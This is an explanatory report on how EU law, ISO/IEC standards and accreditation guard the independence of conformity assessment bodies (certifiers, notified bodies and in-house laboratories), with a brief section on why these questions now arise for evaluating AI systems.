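# Conflict of interest rules for conformity assessment bodies and their application to AI

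## What certifiers do and how their independence can fail

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, process, system or organisation meets requirements set out in a law, standard or contract. Examples include a laboratory measuring how hot a toaster's casing gets and an auditor reviewing a hospital's procedures for sterilising instruments. The organisations that do this work are called conformity assessment bodies, or "certifiers" for short when they issue certificates. Many are commercial firms, and the companies they assess usually pay them. Legislators and standards organisations try to keep the assessments honest through conflict of interest rules, which cover who may own a certifier, what else it may sell, how it may pay its staff and who supervises it.

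### Who assesses, and how

The field takes most of its vocabulary from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint standard of the two main international standards organisations. Assessment is first-party when the maker or supplier of a thing does it, and third-party when it comes from someone who is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the thing as a user. (There is a second party too, the buyer: a supermarket that sends its own people to look at a supplier's packing plant, say.)

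Whether an audit is first-party or third-party depends on who controls it. If a consultant audits a company's factory on the company's behalf and under its direction, the audit is still first-party. But a certifier can sign a contract with a manufacturer, take its money and remain a third party. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority. Under that narrow definition, a certifier could count as independent of a client that provides half its income. A more useful definition is the absence of ties of ownership, money, work or control. Independence is meant to protect impartiality, which means judging without bias.

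The standards distinguish between testing, inspection and auditing, which people often run together in ordinary speech. Testing establishes one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure; ISO's public introduction, *Conformity assessment*, gives the example of a blood test. An inspector examines a thing and decides whether it meets the requirements, sometimes by following a detailed checklist and sometimes by professional judgement, as with the regular check of a fire extinguisher. An auditor gathers information, often about how an organisation runs its affairs, and works out how far it meets criteria fixed in advance. Auditors of management systems see only a sample of an organisation's activities, so a clean audit does not guarantee that everything conforms (International Accreditation Service, *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 4*, 2016).

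Certification is a third party's written statement that something meets the requirements, based on earlier tests, inspections or audits. When the maker issues the statement itself, it is called a "declaration".

These activities vary in how much discretion they give the assessor, and a conflict of interest can do the most damage where that discretion is greatest. A second laboratory can often repeat a temperature measurement on the same toaster. It is much harder to reconstruct why an auditor chose a particular forty files to examine, or why a certifier decided that a borderline finding was minor.

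### The chain of supervision in the EU

European governments once did more of this work themselves. According to the European Commission's *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2016* (2016), legislators used to write detailed technical requirements into law, usually because they did not trust companies to be careful about health and safety. In some sectors, such as measuring instruments, public authorities also issued the certificates. In 1985 the member states' ministers decided that new laws would state only the essential requirements and technical standards would supply the detail. In many cases the manufacturer's own declaration would be enough to show that a product complied. But each country now had to admit products that it had not checked. The negotiators of the first such laws found that shared requirements and standards did not create enough trust between governments,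 so they also needed common rules on who may assess products and how.

The present version of those rules dates from 2008. Its core is the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes as a set of reference provisions for use in each product law. Legislators may depart from this template, though they have made a political commitment to respect it.

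Suppose EU law requires a company that makes gas boilers to use a notified body, which is a conformity assessment body that a member state has designated for this kind of work. The company chooses the notified body, which can be in a different country because notified bodies may offer their services throughout the EU. The two sign a contract, and the notified body examines the boiler. If the boiler does not meet the requirements, the notified body must demand corrections and withhold the certificate. If it does, the company receives the certificate, declares that the boiler conforms and puts the CE marking on it. The company remains legally responsible for the boiler throughout.

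Before the notified body could take on this job, it had to be examined itself. A national accreditation body normally does this first. Accreditation is a formal finding that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent, based on a standard such as ISO/IEC 17065, which covers product certifiers. The certifier then applies with its accreditation certificate to its country's notifying authority, which decides whether to designate it. A country may also check certifiers without accreditation, but it must then show its evidence to the other member states. The authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object, or two months if there was no accreditation.

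After designating a body, the notifying authority must monitor it, and must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation if the body no longer meets the requirements. The authority itself may not sell assessments or consultancy on a commercial basis, because that would create the same conflict of interest at the supervisory level. The Commission must investigate whenever it has doubts about a notified body, but under the 2008 template it cannot remove the body from the list itself and has to ask the member state to act.

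Four organisations are therefore involved in one boiler certificate. Three of them mainly examine the certifier's staff, procedures and ties, and do not routinely re-examine the boiler. Separate market surveillance authorities can do that when they have reason to think a product on sale is dangerous.

The reliability of such a chain also depends on the national authority responsible for it. The TÜV-Verband, which has a stake in the matter because it represents German testing and certification companies, complained in October 2026 that member states still differ considerably in how they apply, supervise and enforce the common product rules. If it is right, the differences matter a good deal, because a designation from even the laxest authority is valid everywhere. The Commission plans to revise the framework, which the governments of Finland, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden welcomed in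 their *Non-paper of FI, NL, PT, SE on the upcoming European Product Act* (2026).

### The client chooses and pays

Certifiers are paid by the clients they assess, a difficulty the trade openly acknowledges. In their 2008 Decision, the European Parliament and Council refer to a notified body "chosen by the manufacturer". ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifiers of management systems, describes a certifier's revenue from its clients as "a potential threat to impartiality", a passage quoted in *Upartiskhet og uavhengighet* (2022) by Norway's accreditation body, Norsk akkreditering. The International Accreditation Service omits the word "potential" in its summary of the same clause.

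The prospect of future work threatens a certifier's independence more than the fee for the current job. Certificates expire, new models need certifying, and factories need repeat inspections, and each time the client can choose another certifier. Clients can put pressure on certifiers without asking for favours, because if they gradually move to those who ask fewer questions, other certifiers will notice who gets the work. The people who rely on the certificate, such as a family sleeping above a boiler, have no say in who issues it.

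Some forces discourage certifiers from being lenient. A certificate from a firm with a bad reputation is worth little, and a notified body that loses its designation loses its business. Many manufacturers also want to know whether their products are defective, since they are liable if they are. Letting manufacturers choose their certifier also brings competition on price, speed and expertise. Notified bodies must inform others that assess the same products about negative results, so a manufacturer whose product has failed cannot simply switch to an assessor who knows nothing about it. But that duty applies only when someone has refused a certificate, so it does nothing about an assessor lenient enough never to refuse one. And reputation disciplines a certifier only as far as outsiders can find out that it was wrong, which for many products happens late or never.

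### Five threats

Accountants have long had this problem, and their classification of it is the most convenient. IESBA, the international ethics board for the accountancy profession, sorts threats to an accountant's judgement into five kinds. More than 130 jurisdictions adopt, use or refer to its code.

*Self-interest* arises when the assessor stands to gain or lose by the result. This can work against the client, as when a garage that tests cars for roadworthiness also repairs them and so earns more when it finds a fault. But a certifier who hopes for repeat business usually has an interest in favouring the client.

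*Self-review* means judging one's own earlier work. A translator who proofreads her own translation tends to miss errors because she reads what she meant to write, even when she has no money at stake and wants to get it right.

*Familiarity* comes from long or close acquaintance. A food inspector who has visited the same kitchen for ten years and likes the cook may stop looking behind the fridge.

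*Advocacy* arises when the assessor has been promoting the client's case. For example, an estate agent who has been telling buyers that a house is a bargain is the wrong person to value it for the bank.

*Intimidation* is pressure from the client, whether the threat is real or perceived. For example, a landlord might tell an electrician that if the wiring in this flat fails inspection, someone else will get the other twenty flats. Intimidation overlaps with self-interest, because the electrician would have a financial reason to pass the wiring even if the landlord said nothing. But an open threat may leave evidence for a supervisor, such as a witness or an email.

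The list in ISO/IEC 17021-1 includes four of these threats and omits advocacy, though it is not presented as complete. The omission matters less for certifiers than it might seem, because advocacy usually arises from consultancy (helping to design, make, install or maintain something that is later assessed), which the standards address separately. One relationship can create several threats. Accredia (2019), Italy's accreditation body, classifies consultancy by a certifier as both a self-interest and a self-review threat, because the firm wants to keep a customer and may end up assessing its own advice.

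### Five kinds of safeguard

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) asks accountants to consider whether a reasonable and well-informed outsider would find a threat to their independence acceptable. If not, the accountant has to remove its cause, reduce it with safeguards or turn down the work. For conformity assessment, it helps to divide the possible measures more finely, by how each affects the relationship between assessor and client.

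The bluntest way to prevent a conflict of interest is to ban the tie that creates it. Under the 2008 Decision, a notified body may not design, make, sell or maintain the products it assesses, or offer consultancy that conflicts with its independence. A ban works well when a supervisor can see the tie and the certifier can operate without it. But a ban cannot remove the certifier's financial tie to its clients as long as they pay for certificates.

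A milder option is to keep the tie but separate the people or units involved. For example, one employee inspects and another decides whether to certify, or the firm changes auditors every few years so that none becomes too friendly with the client. EU law goes as far as allowing an accredited in-house body, a separate part of a manufacturer, to assess the manufacturer's own products under some procedures. Separation helps most against self-review and familiarity, and less against self-interest, because the inspector and the decision-maker still work for an organisation that wants the customer's business.

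Disclosure makes a tie known without removing it. For example, a doctor who recommends a drug might mention that its maker paid for her research. Disclosure takes little effort and helps a reader who can discount the advice or ask someone else, but a person buying a boiler can hardly do either.

Supervisors can also check the assessor's work through accreditation, monitoring by the notifying authority, and back-checks, in which someone else repeats an assessor's measurement to see whether the original result was truthful. The back-check tests the result most directly, since it can catch a false result whatever the motive behind it. It requires that the item assessed is still available in the same state, that the measurement is repeatable, and that the second assessor does not depend on the same client.

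The most drastic kind of remedy stops the client from choosing the assessor or paying it directly. Learner drivers, for example, do not choose their examiner. A regulator could likewise assign certifiers from a list, or pay them from a common fund to which all manufacturers contribute. This addresses the source of the conflict, because a certifier that the client cannot drop has much less reason to please it. The drawback is that a public authority has to choose well, and the client's interest in speed and expertise counts for less. Choice and payment can also be handled separately, so that a manufacturer pays a fixed fee to an assessor it did not choose, or chooses an assessor that someone else pays.

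### Why the question now arises for AI

Legislators designed these arrangements for physical products, and AI has begun to test them. The EU's AI Act requires conformity assessment for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, but it lets the developer do the assessment itself for all but a few of them. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also test their own models and choose most of the outside evaluators who test them. Such an evaluator may depend on the developer for access as well as a fee, because it often cannot examine an unreleased model without the developer's permission.

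## How EU law, ISO/IEC 17065 and accreditation keep a certifier independent

Most of the EU's general rules on a certifier's independence are in Article R17 of the European Parliament and Council's 2008 Decision. A member state may designate a conformity assessment body only if it meets the article's requirements, which include staying out of certain activities. Article 31 of the AI Act is an adapted version of Article R17. ISO/IEC 17065 covers much of the same material in more detail, but its requirements differ slightly from the Decision's, so a certifier can meet one set without meeting the other.

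### Article R17

A notified body must have legal personality under national law, and this determines which entity counts as the certifier. Another company in the same corporate group is a separate legal person, so the article's strictest bans do not extend to it.

The body must also be a third party, independent of the organisation or product it assesses. The one exception is that a body belonging to a trade association can qualify even if the association represents the companies that design, make, install or maintain the products. A federation of boiler manufacturers could therefore own a test house that certifies boilers, provided the test house demonstrates that it is independent and has no conflict of interest. The Decision doesn't say how to demonstrate this. One argument for the exception is that an industry's own laboratory may know the product best and no single manufacturer controls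 it. But sharing ownership doesn't remove the members' common interest in making certificates easy to get.

The certifier, its top management and its assessment staff may not be the designer, manufacturer, supplier, installer, purchaser, owner, user or maintainer of the products they assess, or the authorised representative of anyone who is. There are two exceptions. The certifier may use such products where its own operations need them, and staff may use them for personal purposes, such as heating their homes with a boiler. The same people may not be directly involved in designing, making, marketing, installing, using or maintaining the products either. The ban on marketing addresses advocacy, the threat missing from ISO/IEC 17021-1's list. A certifier that had helped to sell a boiler would find it hard to declare the boiler unsafe later.

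Consultancy falls under a broader and vaguer rule. Certifiers and their staff may not engage in any activity that may conflict with their independence of judgement or integrity, and the Decision adds that this applies "in particular" to consultancy services. It is unclear whether this bans all consultancy or only consultancy that creates a conflict. The second reading fits the wording better, because the sentence about consultancy only illustrates the one before it. But the rule covers any activity that "may conflict", so an authority could easily justify rejecting a certifier with a consulting arm.

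Certifiers must also be free from "all pressures and inducements, particularly financial" that might influence their judgement, especially from people with an interest in the result. Nobody reads this literally, because the client who pays the fee has such an interest, and a literal reading would rule out almost every commercial notified body. In practice the rule has to mean pressure beyond the ordinary fee, but the Decision does not define what counts as an ordinary fee.

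The rule on pay is much more precise. The pay of top managers and assessment staff may not depend on how many assessments the body carries out or on their results. An inspector on a fixed salary earns the same whether a boiler passes or fails, and earns nothing extra by rushing through three boilers in a day instead of two. The rule does not cover sales staff or the owners, whose dividends depend on how many clients the firm has. A profit-related bonus for the managing director is a harder case, because profit is not the same as the number of assessments but rises and falls with it in a firm that sells only assessments.

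Finally, the certifier must take out liability insurance, unless the state assumes the liability or is itself responsible for the assessment. The Decision sets no minimum sum. Insurance makes it more likely that someone injured by a badly certified product can collect any damages a court awards against the certifier. It could make the certifier more careful, because an insurer may charge a careless firm more, or less careful, because the insurer bears most of the loss.

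### Subsidiaries and subcontractors

Under Article R20, the European Parliament and Council allow a notified body to subcontract tasks, such as burner tests it has no rig for, or to assign them to a subsidiary. The subcontractor or subsidiary must meet the requirements of Article R17, and the notified body must inform the notifying authority. The notified body remains fully responsible for the work, wherever the other firm is based. It must also keep records of how it checked the other firm's qualifications and what work that firm did.

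The manufacturer, as the client, must also agree to the subcontracting. This presumably protects its trade secrets, but it also gives the manufacturer a say in who tests the product, as well as its choice of certifier. Article R20 does not require the manufacturer to give a reason for refusing a laboratory, so it could refuse one for being strict.

The Decision is less strict about subsidiaries that play no part in the assessment. The certifier must ensure that their activities do not affect its objectivity or impartiality, but the Decision does not ban them from any specific activity.

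### What ISO/IEC 17065 adds

ISO/IEC 17065 applies to certifiers of products, processes and services. Laboratories, inspection bodies and certifiers of management systems have their own standards, and certifiers of AI management systems have had one since 2025 (ISO/IEC 42006). The current text of ISO/IEC 17065 replaced a 1996 guide in 2012, and ISO/IEC counted stronger impartiality requirements among the main changes. *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014), from IECEx, an international certification system for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, reproduces the standard's requirements with their original numbering.

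Clause 4.2 requires the certifier to keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those that come from its activities, its relationships or the relationships of its staff. A note lists the usual sources, including ownership, shared personnel, finances, contracts, marketing and commissions for bringing in new clients. When the certifier finds a risk, it must be able to show how it "eliminates or minimizes" that risk. A certifier may therefore carry on with a known conflict as long as it has reduced it enough, which someone has to judge.

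The certifier depends on its staff for much of this information. Everyone involved in certification signs a commitment to declare any past or present tie with the supplier or designer of a product they will work on. They must also declare their employer's ties, which matters because many certifiers use assessors who work mainly for someone else. But the certifier itself does the searching, and it has less reason than anyone to find a problem.

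#### Services a certifier may not offer

Clause 4.2.6 bars a certifier from designing, making, installing, distributing or maintaining a product that it certifies, and from providing consultancy to its clients. Where the certificate also requires an evaluation of the client's management system, the certifier may not advise on that system or carry out the client's internal audits. It may still explain its findings and clarify what the requirements mean. In practice, it must be hard to separate explaining why a boiler failed from advising how to fix it. For example, a certifier can report that the flue gas is too hot, but suggesting a longer heat exchanger would be design work.

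The standard's definition of consultancy is narrower than the everyday one. It covers only help with the thing to be certified. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, therefore says in *Question 48.14 Management of CB's impartiality* (2024) that a certifier may advise a client in a field in which it does not certify. Such advice is "not strictly prohibited", but the certifier has to assess the risk to its impartiality.

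So a firm that certifies a company's boilers may also sell that company advice on office fire drills. This avoids self-review, because the certifier will never have to judge its own advice, but it deals less well with self-interest. A client that buys both certificates and advice can threaten to withdraw both sources of income, and the certifier itself assesses how serious that risk is. A notified body must also comply with Article R17, which has no such narrow definition and covers any activity that may conflict with independence of judgement, so it would be unwise to rely on European Accreditation's answer alone.

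#### Related companies and former consultants

A certifier cannot avoid the ban by moving its consultants into a subsidiary, because clause 4.2.6 also covers companies it controls. Clauses 4.2.7 and 4.2.8 set milder rules for other related companies, which keep certain people apart but do not forbid the advice. Whatever its relationship with a consultant, the certifier may not suggest that hiring them would make certification simpler, easier, faster or cheaper.

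A certifier may hire someone who provided consultancy on a product in a previous job. Under ISO/IEC 17065, that person may not review the product or decide on its certificate until a cooling-off period has passed. The certifier sets the length of the period unless the certification scheme does so. A note gives two years as a common period, but this is not a requirement, so a certifier could set a shorter period if it could defend it. The rule applies only to reviewing and deciding. For people who do testing or inspection, ISO/IEC 17065 refers to the standards for laboratories and inspection bodies.

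#### The impartiality mechanism

Clause 5.2 requires every certifier to have a "mechanism for safeguarding its impartiality", which is usually a committee of people with different interests in the certificates. Its members might include clients, clients' customers, consumer organisations, trade associations and regulators. The committee gives input on the certifier's impartiality policies and on any tendency to let commercial considerations compromise its impartiality. No single interest may predominate, and the certifier's own staff count as one interest. The committee must have access to all the information it needs.

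The committee also has some power, at least on paper. If top management does not follow its input, it has the right to act independently, for example by informing the accreditation body or the authorities. In doing so it must respect the confidentiality of both client and certifier, which limits what it can disclose publicly. Management should disregard input that conflicts with the certifier's operating procedures, though it should record why. This exception is broad because the certifier normally writes those procedures.

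European Accreditation's other answers show that the clause demands little of the committee. The certifier's staff may vote on it, according to *Question 44.6 ISO/IEC 17065* (2022), and several of them, including top managers, may attend as observers. A consumer representative who suspects the managing director of pressuring inspectors may therefore have to raise it in the director's presence. A one-person committee is unlikely to be accepted, because in *Question 43.9 ISO/IEC 17065 Cl. 5.2.1 Person Mechanism for Impartiality* (2022) the association rejected the idea that one person could speak for several important interests. According to *Question 50.4 Competence criteria and evaluation for members of committee* (2025), the standards set no competence requirements for members unless they also take part in certification work. An accreditation body can, however, enforce the requirement that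 the certifier identify the right parties and consult them in a balanced way.

#### Separating evaluation from decision

ISO/IEC 17065 divides certification into evaluation, review and decision. Evaluation means gathering the evidence, for example by testing a boiler. Someone who took no part in the evaluation must then review the results, and the same is true of the decision on the certificate. One person may do both, so each certificate needs at least two people.

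A tester who wanted to favour a client would therefore need a reviewer who was careless or willing to go along. But the reviewer works from the tester's records. If the tester noticed a crack in the casing and left it out of the report, the file would still look complete to the reviewer.

### Who supervises the accreditation bodies

Certifiers pay for their own accreditation, so accreditation bodies could face the same conflict of interest. The European Parliament and Council tried to prevent this with Regulation (EC) No 765/2008, which they adopted on the same day as the Decision.

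The Regulation allows each member state only one national accreditation body, which must operate on a not-for-profit basis. That body may not offer assessments or consultancy, own shares in a certifier or have any other financial or managerial interest in one. It may not compete with certifiers or with other countries' accreditation bodies. A certifier must normally apply for accreditation in the country where it is established. It can apply elsewhere only in a few situations, such as when its own country has no accreditation body or has one that does not cover the certifier's activity.

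This is a much stronger remedy than anything in Article R17. A boiler manufacturer can drop a notified body that it finds too strict, but a notified body usually cannot switch to another accreditation body if it finds its own too strict. The legislators took away this choice for notified bodies on the same day that they kept it for manufacturers.

Because each national accreditation body is a monopoly, it has no competitor to expose it if it is lax or slow. The Regulation addresses this through peer evaluation. European Accreditation organises regular examinations of each national body by people from the others and publishes the results. Authorities throughout the EU must then accept the accreditation certificates of a body that has passed. The evaluators' own organisations will soon be examined in the same way, which may make them more thorough or more reluctant to criticise.

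### From accreditation to notification

Accreditation establishes that a certifier meets a standard, but a member state has to know whether the certifier meets the law. Under Article R18 of the Decision, the authorities presume that a certifier meets Article R17 if it meets the relevant harmonised standard (one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal), but only as far as the standard covers that article's requirements.

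National accreditation bodies have a common policy on which standards to use when accrediting bodies for notification. European Accreditation's *EA Document on Accreditation for Notification Purposes* (2020), usually known as EA-2/17, is mandatory for them unless a national authority has published different requirements. EU product law divides conformity assessment into lettered procedures called modules. In module B, for instance, a notified body examines the design of a product type, and in module D it assesses the manufacturer's quality system for production. EA-2/17 assigns a preferred standard to each module. For most modules this is ISO/IEC 17065, but for module H, where the notified body approves the manufacturer's entire quality system, it is the standard for management system certifiers. If an authority requires a different standard, EA-2/17 adds clauses from other standards to cover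 what is missing.

The document also maps each paragraph of Article R17 to the matching clauses in five standards, and warns that a matching clause may not cover the whole legal duty. For example, EA-2/17 matches the rule on pay to clauses 4.2.3, 4.2.4 and 5.2 of ISO/IEC 17065, which concern identifying risks, dealing with them and running the impartiality mechanism. None of these clauses forbids pay by results. A certifier that paid its inspectors per boiler would break Article R17, but could argue under the standard that it had identified and minimised the risk.

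The Decision and the standard also differ in smaller ways. The Decision requires liability insurance, while the standard also accepts financial reserves. The Decision requires the client's agreement to subcontracting, while the standard only requires the certifier to tell the client in advance and give it a chance to object.

The gap between the accreditation standards and EU law is widest for laboratories. European Accreditation considers the impartiality criteria in ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory standard, not enough to presume that a laboratory meets the third-party requirement or complies with the bans in Article R17, so the accreditation body has to check the laboratory directly against the law. Among inspection bodies, only "Type A" ones, which are fully independent third parties, can normally become notified bodies. In every case, the accreditation body must verify compliance with both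 the standard and the law. Where a product law requires a standard that overlaps with its own provisions, the stricter provision applies.

### A sister company that advised the client

To compare the rules, suppose a manufacturer hires a consultancy to redesign the safety cut-off on its gas boiler, then asks a notified body to certify the boiler. The consultancy and the notified body are separate companies wholly owned by the same holding company.

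Redesigning the cut-off is plainly consultancy under ISO/IEC 17065. Clause 4.2.6 would prevent certification if the notified body or its subsidiary had done the work. But under clause 7.6.4, a certifier controls another company only if it owns a majority of it, holds a majority on its board, or has documented authority over it within a group. A certifier normally has none of these over a sister company, because the holding company controls both, and the test does not count the holding company's control.

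The standard therefore allows the certificate only if the certifier ensures that the consultancy's activities do not compromise the certifier's impartiality. The certifier's managers, reviewers and decision-makers must also take no part in the consultancy's work, and the consultancy's staff must not be involved in managing the certifier, reviewing the evaluation or deciding on the certificate.

The result is a little odd, because the money goes to the same owner whether the consultancy is a subsidiary or a sister company. If the boiler fails because of the cut-off, one of the holding company's firms embarrasses another, and both may lose a customer. Separating the staff prevents people from judging their own work, but the owner still has an interest in the outcome.

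The Decision is no clearer about sister companies. Its ban on design work applies to the notified body, its top management and its assessment staff, and its rule on group companies mentions only subsidiaries and subcontractors, which a sister company is not. That leaves the general requirements that the notified body be independent of the product, be free from financial pressure and have its impartiality guaranteed. A notifying authority could reject the arrangement on those grounds, or it could be satisfied with separate offices, separate managers and a written risk analysis. Two national authorities could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same corporate group without either misreading the text.

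Small changes in the facts lead to different answers:

| Change in the facts | ISO/IEC 17065 | Decision 768/2008 |
|---|---|---|
| The certifier owns the consultancy | Forbidden (4.2.6) | Left to judgement: the subsidiary's work must not affect impartiality (R17) |
| The certifier's managing director also runs the consultancy | Forbidden (4.2.8) | Forbidden if the director was directly involved in the design, otherwise left to judgement (R17) |
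| The engineer who redesigned the cut-off now works for the certifier | May not review the boiler or decide on it during the cooling-off period (4.2.10) | Left to judgement: R17 has no cooling-off period |
| The consultancy also tests the boiler as the certifier's subcontractor | Left to judgement: its involvement must not compromise the credibility of the results (6.2.2.4) | Forbidden: a subcontractor must meet R17 itself (R20) |
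| The consultancy advised the manufacturer only on its payroll | Permitted, if the certifier has dealt with any risk to impartiality (4.2.3, 4.2.7) | Permitted, unless it may conflict with independence (R17) |

ISO/IEC 17065 is stricter than EU law about people and subsidiaries but less strict about subcontractors. An accredited notified body has to satisfy both. The hardest case is still the one where the certifier's sister company did the design work and the two companies share an owner but no staff. Stricter rules apply to certifiers of medical devices.

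### Paperwork and the client's fee

Even with these safeguards, the manufacturer picks the certifier and pays it. Neither the Decision nor ISO/IEC 17065 caps the share of a certifier's income that may come from one client. The standard does require the certifier to provide, on request, general information about its fees and a description of how it finances itself, but this disclosure does not change the fee. Many of the other safeguards are documents, such as risk analyses, signed declarations and the minutes of a committee whose members need no expertise, and a lenient certifier could keep all of these in order.

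The complaint about paperwork is only partly fair, because EA-2/17 normally requires accreditation bodies to watch certifiers carry out their on-site work, a practice called witnessing. They do this before granting accreditation where they can. A new certifier often has no clients yet, because it needs accreditation to become a notified body. The accreditation body may then use a comparable case or a simulated exercise. It may also grant accreditation on condition that it can attend the first real assessment, but must then ensure that the certifier issues no accredited certificates until the accreditation body has seen that work done properly.

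But witnessing is better at revealing incompetence than bias, and European Accreditation itself describes the purpose of witnessing as establishing competent performance. An inspector who knows that the accreditation body is in the room has good reason to be strict that day. For module B, where the notified body examines the design, EA-2/17 particularly favours reading files and interviewing the technical staff. A careful reader of the files may well find a certificate that the evidence does not support, but would struggle to spot a false measurement, because it looks the same on paper as a true one. EA-2/17 does not describe back-checks, which could expose false measurements.

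Defenders of the system can argue that the rules change who inside the firm feels pressure from the fee. The inspector's salary does not depend on the result, and a second person makes the decision. To favour a client, management would have to put pressure on its staff, and open pressure can leave evidence. This argument seems right for a single corrupt inspector or a manager who wants one particular certificate. The rules help much less when a whole firm has gradually become more lenient, because then nobody needs to give an instruction.

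Authorities could look for that kind of drift in information they already have. Notified bodies must report every certificate that they refuse, restrict, suspend or withdraw. An authority could compare refusal rates among bodies that assess the same products, and ask a body that has refused nobody in five years to explain why. A low rate would prove nothing by itself, since some certifiers attract better manufacturers, but it would be a reason to retest samples of the body's certified products that are on sale. The Decision does not require authorities to make this comparison.

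### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

The standard and the EU framework are both under revision. ISO/IEC (2025) put a draft amendment to ISO/IEC 17065 to a vote between August and October 2025. The responsible committee's members later decided to issue a consolidated new edition instead, according to the Japanese Standards Association's briefing *令和8年度 第2回ISO上層委員会 報告会* (2026). On 10 July 2026, the text was still waiting for the vote on its final draft.

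The revision of ISO/IEC 17065 will not toughen the independence rules. The Association says the changes are limited to newer terminology, updated references and a replacement for clause 8.8, which covers preventive actions in the certifier's own management system. Its list does not include the rules on consultancy, related companies or the impartiality mechanism. The draft amendment also refines the definition of objectivity to focus on freedom from bias. The standard for inspection bodies changed more, with its new edition of March 2026 reducing three categories of independence to two, Type A and everything else.

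The EU revision is potentially more important. In December 2025 the European Commission opened a public consultation on the 2008 framework, which aligns 30 EU legal acts. One stated aim was to "better address the inadequate practices of notified bodies". Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025) lists legislative options already under discussion in summer 2025, including making notified bodies more efficient and transparent and strengthening oversight of them. Both would add to the checks on certifiers without changing who chooses or pays them.

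The Commission told the European Parliament (2026) that it expected to adopt its proposal in the third quarter of 2026, as part of a European Product Act that also covers market surveillance and standardisation. The Commission published its standardisation proposals in early October (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). Notified bodies remain subject to the product laws built on the 2008 template until the Parliament and the Council adopt a replacement.

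## Laboratories owned by or tied to manufacturers

A manufacturer cannot own the notified body that certifies its products, because notified bodies must be third parties. But regulators and certification schemes often accept tests from a laboratory that the manufacturer owns. Some require little more than a separate reporting line, while others require an engineer from the certifier to be present during testing.

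### The accredited in-house body

Article R21 of the European Parliament and Council's 2008 Decision limits accredited in-house bodies, which assess their own company's products, to four modules (A1, A2, C1 and C2). In all four, the manufacturer controls its own production and declares that the product conforms, and extra tests support the declaration. Modules A1 and C1 require tests on particular aspects of every item, such as a pressure test on each vessel, while A2 and C2 require checks on samples at random intervals. Only the C modules follow a notified body's examination of the design. The manufacturer decides whether its in-house body or a notified body handles the extra tests. An in-house body can therefore test finished products, but it cannot approve a design or a factory's quality system.

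The in-house body must be a separate and distinct part of the company. Neither it nor its staff may help design, make, supply, install or maintain the products they assess. It must be accredited and must show the national accreditation body that its reporting lines protect its impartiality. A test manager who answered to the head of production would presumably fail this requirement, though Article R21 does not prescribe a particular structure. The article also omits some of the rules for notified bodies, including the ban on paying staff by results and the duty to take out insurance.

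An in-house body may work only for its own company, so it cannot compete with notified bodies for the business of its owner's rivals. The restriction also makes it completely dependent on one client, which would be alarming in a notified body. In-house testers have less reason than commercial ones to worry that the client will go elsewhere, but the client sets their salaries and decides on their promotions.

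Member states notify only bodies that carry out third-party assessments, and an in-house body is first-party by definition. It therefore does not appear on the Commission's public list, and other member states cannot object before it starts work. The notifying authority can ask for information about its accreditation, but nobody has to send that information without a request. In-house bodies are also exempt from the duty of notified bodies to share negative results. The accreditation body does most of the supervision.

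Legislators decide product by product whether to allow accredited in-house bodies. The EU's 2016 directive on the interoperability of railways allows them in Article 35, which repeats the conditions of Article R21 and adds two modules specific to railways. A company that makes train components can therefore use its own accredited body for some tests. The 2013 directive on recreational craft rules out in-house bodies for modules A1 and C1, so a boatbuilder who uses those modules has to involve a notified body.

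### Inspectors and laboratories inside larger companies

International standards also make room for assessors who belong to the company they assess. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, divided them into three types:

| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Independent third party | Separate part of an organisation that makes, supplies or uses the kind of item inspected | Part of such an organisation, but not necessarily a separate one |
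| Clients | Anyone | Only its parent organisation | Its parent and outsiders |
| Main safeguard | No role in making, selling, using or maintaining the items, and no link through ownership to anyone who has one | Inspectors have no role in making, using or maintaining the items | Normally, nobody inspects an item that they themselves made or installed |

A chemical company's department for inspecting its own pressure vessels would be Type B and closely resembles the in-house body of Article R21. A heating firm that installs boilers and also inspects other installers' work could be Type C. Type C is the least independent of the three types, because the firm's inspectors may be checking the work of a competitor or a colleague.

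The March 2026 edition merged Types B and C, so customers can no longer tell from the label alone whether an inspection body works only for its parent or also sells to outsiders. This seems a loss, because the two arrangements create different conflicts.

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories, does not classify them by independence. A laboratory may be a company or a defined part of one, and its parent may make the products it tests. The laboratory must document its place in the parent organisation and manage risks to its impartiality, much as a certifier must. Its managers may not let commercial or financial pressure compromise that impartiality. A note in the 2005 edition advised laboratories in larger organisations to make sure that departments such as production and marketing did not influence results. The current edition, from 2017, relies on the general duty to manage risks.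 A laboratory can therefore meet its standard while belonging to the manufacturer, unlike a certifier under ISO/IEC 17065. This is one reason European Accreditation does not treat laboratory accreditation as proof of third-party status.

Garmin's *SUBTEL, Chile (Resolution 737) Certification Compliance 2026* (2026), a file for Chile's telecommunications regulator, contains a test report from Garmin's own laboratory. The Garmin Compliance Lab, which is accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, tested the Bluetooth radio in a Garmin watch in April and May 2024. The report calls its client, the Garmin design group, "a separate organization", though the two have the same street address. Nobody from the business side watched the tests. One employee wrote the report, which has separate lines for a technical reviewer and an approving manager.

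The watch passed easily. Its transmitter produced at most 2.77 milliwatts against a limit of one watt, and its stray radio emissions were at least 9.5 decibels below the limit, or at most about a ninth of the permitted power. With margins this wide, nobody had much reason to distort the results. A watch that failed by half a decibel a week before its launch would be a better test of the laboratory's independence.

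The report also shows how much a laboratory takes on trust. The design group supplied the antenna gain figure and affirmed that the samples were representative of production. The firmware changed twice during the tests, and the group stated that the changes affected only the test-control pages. The laboratory accepted this and judged that its other results still stood. An outside laboratory might well have done the same, because testers do not know the firmware as its designers do.

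### Tests under a certifier's supervision

Some certifiers let a manufacturer use its own laboratory but send someone to watch the tests. The IECEE, an international certification system for electrical equipment, runs the CB scheme, under which certifiers in many countries accept each other's test reports on products such as kettles and power supplies. The scheme's rules distinguish four stages of using a customer's laboratory.

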